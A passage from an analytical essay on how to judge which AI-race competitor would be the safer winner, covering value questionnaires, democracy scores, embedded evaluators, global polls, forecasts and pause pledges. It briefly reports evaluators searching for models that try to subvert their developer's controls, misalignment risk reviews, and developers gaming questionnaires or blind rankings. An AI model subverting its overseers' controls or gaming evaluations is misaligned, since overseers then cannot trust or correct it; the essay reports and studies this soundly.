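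Haslett and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training data. About half of the text on the internet is in English, and DeepSeek may have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI alleges. The Chinese government requires Chinese models to reflect socialist values, but this seems to have had little effect on these answers.

This weakens the claim that a Chinese victory would spread Chinese morality through the models themselves, but it tells us much less about political power. The researchers left out the World Values Survey questions about security and political regimes, the subjects on which the two governments disagree most, partly because Chinese answers to some of those questions are missing. CAISI's count of official narratives suggests that Chinese models may differ more on politics than on divorce. A model's answers also reveal little about the people who control it,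 since a government could use a model that gives liberal answers about marriage to track dissidents.

Developers could also train a model to give the answers that score best on a questionnaire. They had little reason to do so for this study, but they would have more if the results helped decide who should win.

### Scoring governments

If the winner is a country, the way it governs itself may be a better guide to its future conduct than its AI models. In its 2025 edition, Freedom House, an American nonprofit that long depended mainly on US government grants, gave the United States 84 out of 100 and China 9 for political rights and civil liberties. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, combines ratings from thousands of experts on individual countries. It classes China as a closed autocracy, a country without multiparty elections for its leaders. American funding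 cannot explain the gap between the two countries, since V-Dem also finds one.

The scores also measure whether anyone can stop the people in charge, which claims to be the better winner often leave out. Such restraints can weaken quickly. V-Dem's 2026 report, covering Trump's first year back in office, moved the United States from its top category, liberal democracy, to electoral democracy, which requires free elections but not such strong checks on the government. The gap with China remains very large, but an official who expects a race to last five or ten years cannot assume it will stay the same.

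The Chinese government would not accept the result. In 2021 it published a white paper that described China's system as a "whole-process people's democracy" that should be judged by how well the government serves the public. This objection would be more convincing if Chinese citizens could freely say whether they agreed.

More seriously, democracy at home does not guarantee fair treatment of foreigners. Britain held competitive elections in the 1920s while ruling India without its people's consent. The scores also reflect institutions that depend on human officials, and Anthropic's own argument about repression is that AI could replace those officials. The scores cannot distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI either, because both companies operate under the same government.

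### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access inside an AI company similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to using such evaluators in September 2026 and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October, with a team from METR. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

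According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but cannot block publication.

OpenAI followed a month later with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR and three other organisations that study the behaviour and inner workings of AI models: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with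 OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

Assessors on site can check claims that the institute's panel had to take on trust. They have also contradicted Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR updated its review after Anthropic planned changes. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered the risk of AI taking over the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was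 low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the question and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

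Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and could give its own main conclusions about risk.

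Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under old terms that let Anthropic veto publication. The company redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. Once METR could see much more, it also had to withhold much more. A closer race gives a company more reason to hide what its assessors find, so competition limits what inspections can tell the public.

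### The objection that assessors will be captured

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, criticized Amodei's proposal in September, a month before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) argues that supervisors can restrain banks only because the law puts them there and the government can impose heavy fines. Karpf also thinks money will undermine the assessors, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and an assessor doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He expects the result to resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts until Enron collapsed in 2001.

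Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

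METR's first reports count against the strongest version of this objection, since captured assessors would be unlikely to tell the public that a company's models may have passed its own warning threshold or that the company had hidden most of the key evidence. METR also takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. But the capture Karpf describes would happen over years, so a few months of independence cannot rule it out, and METR can do this work only while companies continue to give it access.

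The Enron comparison supports part of Karpf's case. The law required Enron's audits, but that alone did not protect the independence of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which Enron also paid for consulting. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to their audit clients and created a body to inspect auditors. A law requiring AI assessments would probably work best if it also stopped companies from choosing their assessors and limited how soon an assessor could take a job with the company. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but OpenAI wrote those rules for itself.

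Amodei has since moved towards his critics. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements, one of which is embedded evaluators. Until a law passes, Anthropic and OpenAI can end their arrangements with evaluators. Apollo Research, which benefits from the idea, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments "may not amount to much" if companies give the evaluators too little access or ignore their findings when making decisions.

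### Comparing the tests

The table judges each source of evidence by the conditions for a credible test.

| Evidence | Criteria fixed first? | Judges without a stake? | Hard to game? | Would rivals accept a bad result? | Predicts conduct after winning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety grades for companies | Mostly, but the experts choose the weights | No favourite, but the organiser opposes the race | No, a company can publish better documents | Partly, five of nine answered the survey | Weakly |
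| US government tests of Chinese models | Yes, but by an interested agency | No | Fairly, and others can repeat many of the tests | Not in Beijing | Hardly, they measure misuse today |
| Questionnaires for models | Yes | Yes | No, developers can train the answers | Nobody has asked them | Hardly |
| Democracy scores | Yes | Yes for V-Dem, less clearly for Freedom House | Fairly | Not in Beijing | Somewhat for governments, not for companies |
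| Assessors inside companies | Partly, each company negotiates the scope | Partly, they depend on access | Yes, while access is good | Partly, but the companies control redactions | Somewhat, if access survives a victory |

Embedded assessors come closest to credibly testing an individual company, but so far they have mostly examined companies one at a time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that allowed better comparisons, in which the same assessors examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model. The companies approved which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR found that little of the withheld information mattered to its conclusions.

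A test of which company would be the safer winner could build on that pilot. The assessors would publish their questions beforehand, and each company would agree in writing which answers would count against it. Some questions could cover what would happen after a company won, such as whether anyone outside it could still halt a training run, or whether the assessors would keep their access. Including DeepSeek or Alibaba would be harder, because the US and Chinese governments would probably suspect each other's inspectors of spying.

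## What people outside the contest think

Washington and Beijing would each distrust an inspector from the other, so it makes sense to ask people in countries that are not competing. If competitors vote too, the organisers can discard their votes for themselves, because those votes are nearly worthless as evidence. Similarly, nobody can vote for their own country's song in the Eurovision Song Contest.

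### Whose AI people trust

In June 2026, Public First, a London consultancy, published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The countries, listed in Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern*, were eight advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Public First did not poll in China. It has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs.

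In 11 of the 15 countries, more people thought China was ahead in AI capability than thought the United States was. The exceptions were India, Japan, Vietnam and the United States, according to Wilkins in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a clear majority for China in each of the 11, but Wilkins gives figures short of a majority for Britain (44% for China, 26% for the United States) and Canada (40% and 27%).

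The results for trust were very different. People trusted models from their own country most, then Japan's, with America's just behind. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports each country's net trust, the percentage of people who trust its models minus the percentage who distrust them. Japan scored +22, the United States +16 and China, which ranked tenth, −8.

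People may trust Japan because of its reputation for careful engineering, or because few have reason to fear a Japanese victory, but no Japanese company is among the leaders of the race. Distrust has little effect on which models people use. The Next Web reports that 19% of people outside the United States distrusted American models, and that most of that group used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

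### Discarding the vote for oneself

If each country's net score is a simple average of ratings from the 15 countries, including its own, the self-rating can be removed by multiplying the score by 15, subtracting the self-rating and dividing by 14. The table shows the results for three possible self-ratings. China's score includes no self-rating because the poll did not cover China.

| Models from | Reported net trust | If its self-rating was +30 | If its self-rating was +60 | If its self-rating was +90 |
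|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | +22 | +21 | +19 | +17 |
| United States | +16 | +15 | +13 | +11 |
| China | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The order at the top is therefore fairly safe. The United States would fall below Japan's score in every column, and Japan would lose first place only if its people had rated their own models more than 90 points higher than Americans rated theirs. China could not overtake the United States, because Americans would have had to rate themselves +352 on a scale that stops at +100. China's tenth place is less secure. A country whose score of −5 included a self-rating of +60 would drop to about −10 without it, behind China.

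Removing self-ratings still leaves the poll lopsided, because Americans rated Chinese models but no Chinese respondents rated American ones. In a contest between two countries, rating the rival low has the same effect as rating oneself highly. If Americans gave Chinese models a net score of −50, also removing that rating would raise China's average from −8 to −5. A fairer comparison of the two countries would exclude all answers from both populations.

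In 2025 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports a median of 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The median is the figure for the country in the middle of the list, so one country's trust in itself hardly affects it. But nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU. The EU's median was 54% among those nine and 48% in the other countries, so it kept its lead even without its own members' answers.

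People usually trust their own government more than any of the three, although the size of the preference varies. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, and 89% of Indians did. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country covered, compared with an average of 54%. Counting people's votes for their own country would therefore favor the countries whose citizens trust their government most, whether or not that trust is deserved.

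### The same question a year later

Pew's question about regulation is close to asking who should be in charge of AI, though someone can trust the EU to write rules without wanting a European company to build superintelligence. Pew asked it again in 2026, and this time China came first. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were among those who preferred China.

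The two surveys covered different countries, and the 2025 one included many rich ones, so comparing them does not show a change over time. Each side can still quote the one that favors it. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, used the later figures in *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026). An American official could accurately reply that in 2025, across 25 countries, China had the lowest median trust of the three.

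Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) gives better evidence of a change in general opinion. It is based on a survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. A year earlier, most people still thought better of the United States than of China. In 2026 the United States was ahead in only six countries, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. Among Canadians, favourable views of the United States fell from 57% in 2023 to 33% in 2026, while favourable views of China rose from 14% to 44%.

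Pew links this reversal to President Trump's second term and to improving views of China, and nothing that happened in AI safety over those three years explains it. Pew researcher Moira Fagan told Euronews that China's better image probably affects the answers about AI. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) found the same link a year earlier in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, where people preferred China on AI and also thought better of it in general. Within countries, people on the right trust the United States more as a regulator of AI, and in 19 countries younger adults trust China more than older adults do, according to IT-Online. These numbers could change when Trump leaves office in 2029, even if AI models stay the same.

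Other research is less favourable to China. *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a September poll in which trust in both countries' leadership fell. In Singapore, a survey by RSIS (2025), a school of international studies, found high trust in the national government, local universities and the army to oversee AI, and low confidence in the United States, China and international organisations.

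### What Americans say about leading

Many Americans do not share their leaders' enthusiasm for winning. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% answered extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The age gap was larger, with 56% of people over 64 and 26% of those under 30 giving those answers. The question did not distinguish people who think American leadership would be good for the world from people who think it would be good for Americans.

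Pew also asked which country was more advanced. Only 12% of Americans said the United States and 36% said China, while 18% said the two were equal and 33% were unsure. Yet 51% of Americans had told Public First that their country was ahead, and 24% had chosen China. Pew's "equal" option explains some of the difference, but it cannot easily explain why Public First's respondents favored the United States two to one and Pew's favored China three to one. Many respondents probably had no settled view, so small differences in wording and method could change their answers.

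### What opinion can settle

A large group can reach the right answer even when each member knows little. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. With 18,000 voters who each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right 99.6% of the time. If each has a 49% chance, the majority is wrong 99.6% of the time. Voters who rely on the same news reports don't judge independently, so 18,000 of their opinions may be little better evidence than a handful.

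Experts can measure which country's models are more capable, so the question about capability is a rough check on which case applies. American models were still ahead in 2026, but most people in 11 countries who had an opinion thought otherwise. They might have been thinking of low prices or industrial robots, which would make their answer more reasonable. But people who misjudge which country has the better models today are unlikely to be good at predicting which would handle a superintelligence more safely.

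Opinion about governments can also conflict with better evidence. In Mexico, 35% of people told Pew that the Chinese government respects its people's personal freedoms, and 20% said this of the American government. Freedom House's scores put the United States far above China. Mexicans may have been judging how Washington treats migrants, which is a real grievance, but the scores are a better guide to where a critic of the government is safer.

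Third countries have interests of their own as well. In Pakistan, which buys most of its weapons from China, 84% of people called China a reliable partner and 36% said so of the United States. In the Philippines, which has an American defence treaty and a dispute with Beijing over the South China Sea, 42% called China reliable and 81% said so of the United States. A pollster could exclude military allies and large debtors of either side, but each exclusion would leave fewer countries to poll.

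Everyone has a stake in the winner not causing a catastrophe, and that gives people a reason to judge the competitors carefully. A stake can distort people's judgment when it gives them a reason to want one competitor to win whether or not it is the safer one, as a weapons contract or a territorial dispute might. A Kenyan nurse probably has much less of that kind of stake than an employee of OpenAI or an official in Beijing, even if she knows far less about AI.

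A stronger reply to these doubts is that people who must live under a winner are entitled to a say, however little they know. Patients can refuse an operation without having studied medicine. Some political philosophers hold that everyone affected by a decision should help make it, and few decisions would affect more people than the choice of who controls superintelligence. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that most of the world has little say in how developers build and test AI or how governments control it.

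This argument concerns whose rule people would consent to, so Americans and Chinese should be counted because they would also have to live with the result, even though their preference for their own side should be discarded when judging which winner would be safer. Each person should also carry equal weight, whereas Pew's medians give Sri Lanka as much influence as India. China's lead is much narrower by population than by number of countries. More than a third of the people in Pew's 36 countries live in India, and India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea together hold about two-fifths.

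Leaving China out is a more serious gap on this view, since it excludes about a sixth of humanity. Stanford's index does include Chinese respondents, who are among the most optimistic in the world about AI, but their optimism doesn't show who they want to control it. Direct questions about the government would be hard to interpret. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found in 2024 that over 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. The researchers also gave people lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, which hides each person's view of any one statement. They estimated the Party's support at 50 to 70% by comparing lists with and without the statement about it.

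A poll about who should win can also leave out the answer people prefer. Public First found majorities for a pause in AI development in nearly every country it surveyed, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Someone who wants a pause may still pick the United States or China when a pollster offers only those two, and the side that wins the poll could mistake that reluctant choice for an endorsement.

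### Comparing competitors with their names removed

If opinions about AI mostly follow opinions about countries and companies, hiding the names should help people judge the competitors on their merits. One group would rank the competitors using descriptions of their safety rules, test results, past incidents and arrangements for removing their leaders, with the names left out. A second group would rank them using the same descriptions with the names included. Any difference between the groups' rankings would show how much the names contributed. This is the reverse of the experiment in which a peace plan lost support when its supposed author changed.

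People already compare the quality of models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. On Arena, a website created by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In June 2026 Anthropic held eight of the top ten places in Arena's ranking for web development, and Alibaba and Zhipu held the other two. The voters did not know which country a model came from, and their votes differed greatly from the results of Public First's poll. But web development is only one skill, and Arena's users are not representative of the world's population.

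Hiding names does not stop competitors from gaming a comparison. In 2025 Meta entered a blind comparison with a version of its Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, which ranked far higher than the version it released to the public. A company that knew judges would read its safety rules without its name could likewise hire better writers.

In 2025, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale tried the method on AI models instead of people. They asked four models, one of them from DeepSeek, how much they agreed with short texts on controversial subjects. The models gave similar answers when told nothing about the author. When told that a Chinese person had written the same texts, all four, including DeepSeek's, agreed with them less. Anyone who wants AI to judge the race neutrally would need to hide the names from it too.

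Judging companies or governments without their names is difficult because the details identify them. A reader who knows the industry will recognise Anthropic from a trust that elects most of its board, and anyone will recognise China from a ruling party that no voter can remove. Removing such details would hide the competitors' identities but also discard the evidence that matters most. Names can also be relevant, because a promise is worth less from someone who has broken similar ones, so the descriptions would have to include that record. A panel that knew little about the industry might suit the task better than experts who could guess the names.

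The companies' own staff might be the most revealing judges. If employees of OpenAI and Google rated a set of rules highly without knowing who wrote it, then lowered their rating on learning that Anthropic had, they would see in themselves a kind of bias that most people notice only in others.

### Forecasts that depend on who wins

Another method is to ask skilled forecasters how likely a catastrophe is if an American developer is the first to build superintelligence, and how likely it is if a Chinese developer is. The second probability minus the first is an estimate of the value gap. The forecasters would have no part in the contest, and their records on other questions would show how accurate they are. Metaculus, a forecasting website, already lets users predict one event on the assumption that another does or does not happen.

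Such forecasts can mislead even when every probability is correct. Suppose the race is equally likely to be calm or reckless. The risk of catastrophe is 10% in a calm race and 30% in a reckless one, whoever wins. The United States wins 80% of calm races and 60% of reckless ones, perhaps because a reckless race starts when the American lead has shrunk.

| Outcome | Chance that it happens | Chance that it happens and ends in catastrophe | Risk given this winner |
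|---|---|---|---|
| The United States wins | 70% | 13% | 19% |
| China wins | 30% | 7% | 23% |

The forecasts differ by almost 5 points, although the winner makes no difference to the risk, because a Chinese victory is only a sign that the race was reckless. An official who read the gap as a reason to speed up would make a reckless race more likely and raise the risk. Forecasters can avoid this misleading gap by estimating the two risks separately for calm and reckless races, but they would have to think of every circumstance that, like recklessness, is linked to both the winner and the risk.

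The forecasts may also never be scored, since at most one of the two outcomes will happen and nobody could check either forecast after an extinction. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed one answer, reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. The theory is that the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to think carefully about the question. But if both groups share a mistake, the method rewards them for repeating it.

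The Forecasting Research Institute used this kind of scoring in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The typical AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

Questions that resolve within a few years would be easier to score. Forecasters could predict how many serious security failures American and Chinese developers will each disclose by 2028, or whether a company that takes the lead will keep its outside assessors. Those who did well would earn more trust on the larger question, if how a competitor behaves during the race is some guide to how it would behave after winning.

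## Giving something up as evidence of good faith

Competitors can also give evidence about themselves by doing something that a less scrupulous rival would refuse to do. Any company can say that it would be the safest winner, but delaying a profitable model or letting outsiders halt a training run is a sacrifice that is greatest for a company whose real aim is to win.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

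James Fearon described two ways to make a threat believable in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government sinks costs when it spends something it cannot recover whether or not it keeps its word, such as the money it takes to move an army to the border. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer only if it backs down, for instance by making the threat so publicly that voters would punish a retreat.

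A company can back up a promise of restraint by sinking a cost, such as leaving its chips idle for two months, or by tying its hands, such as giving a regulator the power to stop its training. A public promise to be careful also ties its hands a little, if somebody would punish the company for breaking it.

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, applied this reasoning to distrustful states in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, some states will cooperate if they expect the other side to do the same, others will exploit a cooperative rival, and neither side knows which kind it faces. A trustworthy state can reassure its rival by making a concession that an exploitative state would be unwilling to make. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000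 people and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks in place.

A small example shows how large a sacrifice has to be to show good faith. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 6 units to any AI company, because rivals who trust it slow down too. For each month it pauses, a sincere company loses 1 unit, since it mainly wants AI to turn out well, and an insincere company loses 3, since it mainly wants to be first. If pausing earns that reputation, a pause of between two and six months is worthwhile only for the sincere company.

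| Length of pause | Sincere company's net gain | Insincere company's net gain | Who pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 3 | Both |
| 3 months | 3 | −3 | Only the sincere company |
| 7 months | −1 | −15 | Neither |

The one-month pause is not evidence of sincerity, because the insincere company would copy it. Only a pause of between two and six months distinguishes a sincere company from an insincere one. Kydd's model also has an upper limit, since a concession can be so dangerous that even a trustworthy state will not risk it. If the reputation were worth 12 units, the insincere company would copy any pause shorter than four months, so the sacrifice has to grow with the reward.

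Real companies do not divide so neatly, and outsiders have to guess how much a company is giving up. But if half of sincere companies and a tenth of insincere ones would pause for three months, a pause is evidence of sincerity with a likelihood ratio of 5, the same as passing the hard test in the earlier example.

Giving something up is evidence of a company's motives, but a sincere company may still have a bad safety plan. Sincere leaders may also refuse to pause. If they believe that a rival's victory would add 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, they will find a long delay as painful as leaders who only want power would. A pause therefore identifies companies that are both sincere and modest about how much better a winner they would be, but it also makes those companies less likely to win.

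### The clause in OpenAI's Charter

A competitor that wants the best winner, even if that is someone else, should be able to say in advance when it would stand aside. OpenAI came close to doing this in April 2018, two months after Musk left. In its Charter, a short statement of principles, it warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" was close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

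The promise is generous in one respect, because the other project only has to share OpenAI's broad aims and take safety seriously, even if it is no safer than OpenAI. But OpenAI gave up little by making the promise in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit and AGI seemed far away.

OpenAI kept the Charter when it reorganised its business in October 2025, but it has not published a procedure for applying the clause. The condition about time may be the easiest to meet. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and a leading laboratory's closest rivals can usually match it soon afterwards. That closeness makes it hard to meet another condition, that the other project must get there "before we do". The clause suits a race with a clear leader, but according to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so OpenAI could nearly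 always say that it was just as close.

OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Former OpenAI leaders run it, and the expert panel that graded nine companies on safety ranked it first. Altman has welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but he has not suggested that OpenAI stop competing with Anthropic. To invoke the clause, OpenAI's leaders would have to conclude that a rival met this standard, which is the judgement their position makes hardest, and then explain it to investors and staff whose shares would lose value. Antitrust law might also forbid a company to withdraw in favour of a competitor.

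Outsiders would struggle to enforce the clause. Even Musk's lawsuit over its original mission ended without a ruling on the merits.

OpenAI could rewrite the clause to name specific events that would trigger it. For example, it could promise to stop training larger models and lend a rival half of its computing power if METR and Apollo Research both concluded that the rival was at least as careful as OpenAI and six months ahead. Outsiders could then tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise. Even a private version would be useful, because leaders who could not describe any evidence that would persuade them to help a rival would learn that their confidence does not depend on evidence.

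Amodei made a different promise in his second essay on pacing in November 2026. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is whether anyone can build AI safely, not whether someone else would do it better, and Anthropic would again judge for itself whether the condition had been met.

### Promises to pause

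Companies have made more specific promises about their own models. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's dangerous capabilities outpaced the company's safeguards, and other companies later adopted similar frameworks. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the panel that graded the companies found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or dropped such commitments, which the panel called "moving the goalposts".

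Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company argued that if careful developers paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also had little hope that governments would soon make everyone pause. It promised regular risk reports instead, and said it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

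OpenAI reserved a similar option in April 2025, writing that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would disclose publicly what it had done. Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that some precautions do little good unless the whole industry takes them, so its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Meta's reasons are less clear. Its February 2025 framework promised to stop work on a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" allowed Meta to continue whenever a rival had a similar model.

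Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all gave versions of the same reason, that restraint by one company is pointless if the others carry on. This may be true, but each company's founders also used the argument for entering the race, and a company can use it at almost any time because some competitor will nearly always be carrying on.

In Fearon's terms, the pledges had not tied anyone's hands, because breaking them had so few consequences. Critics cited Anthropic's retreat in November when they declared that it was not a safe company. Days later its shares began trading after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

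Conditional promises are still useful. Two companies that would each rather pause together than race can pause together only if each says it will stop when the other does. Trustworthy states in Kydd's model behave this way. But such a promise helps only if both sides can observe whether its condition is met, and "if others are careful too" leaves each company to judge whether the others are being careful.

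### What Anthropic has offered since September

In September 2026, Amodei set out a three-step plan for "pacing the frontier". Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and those governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn from models advanced enough to misbehave in interesting ways.

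Anthropic has since gone further by delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Anthropic has also held back the release of finished models. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company judged its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, not good enough for them.

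Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated what these steps would achieve. The figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

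| Measure | Who would take it | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if kept up | Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | All frontier companies, by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait to start the run. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race. Both can be right, since a delay can hurt Anthropic commercially without slowing AI much.

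Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, though some of the rise may have come from rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to defeat encryption. If a reputation for caution raises the share price, an insincere company would also give something up to gain one. Amodei's "race to the top" makes this problem worse, because safe behaviour is supposed to win recruits and customers, and the more it does so, the less it reveals about a company's motives.

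Outsiders also have to check that the sacrifice is real. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had merely finished one batch of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Embedded evaluators could answer that if Anthropic let them publish what they found.

Past conduct is mixed evidence of motives. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice.

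The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that a 14-day wait for each generation of models would add up to 84 days, even if Anthropic is six generations away from an AI that it cannot stop. His main objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait until its rivals do. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

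Another commenter on the LessWrong post, RogerDearnaley, defends Anthropic by arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and 60% when anyone else does. That is correct if the gap is 20 points. But if Anthropic's leaders overrate their own company, as most people in their position would, and the true gap is 5 points, the case for continuing is much weaker. Häggström and RogerDearnaley disagree partly about morality, but also about the size of this gap, which nobody outside the race has estimated.

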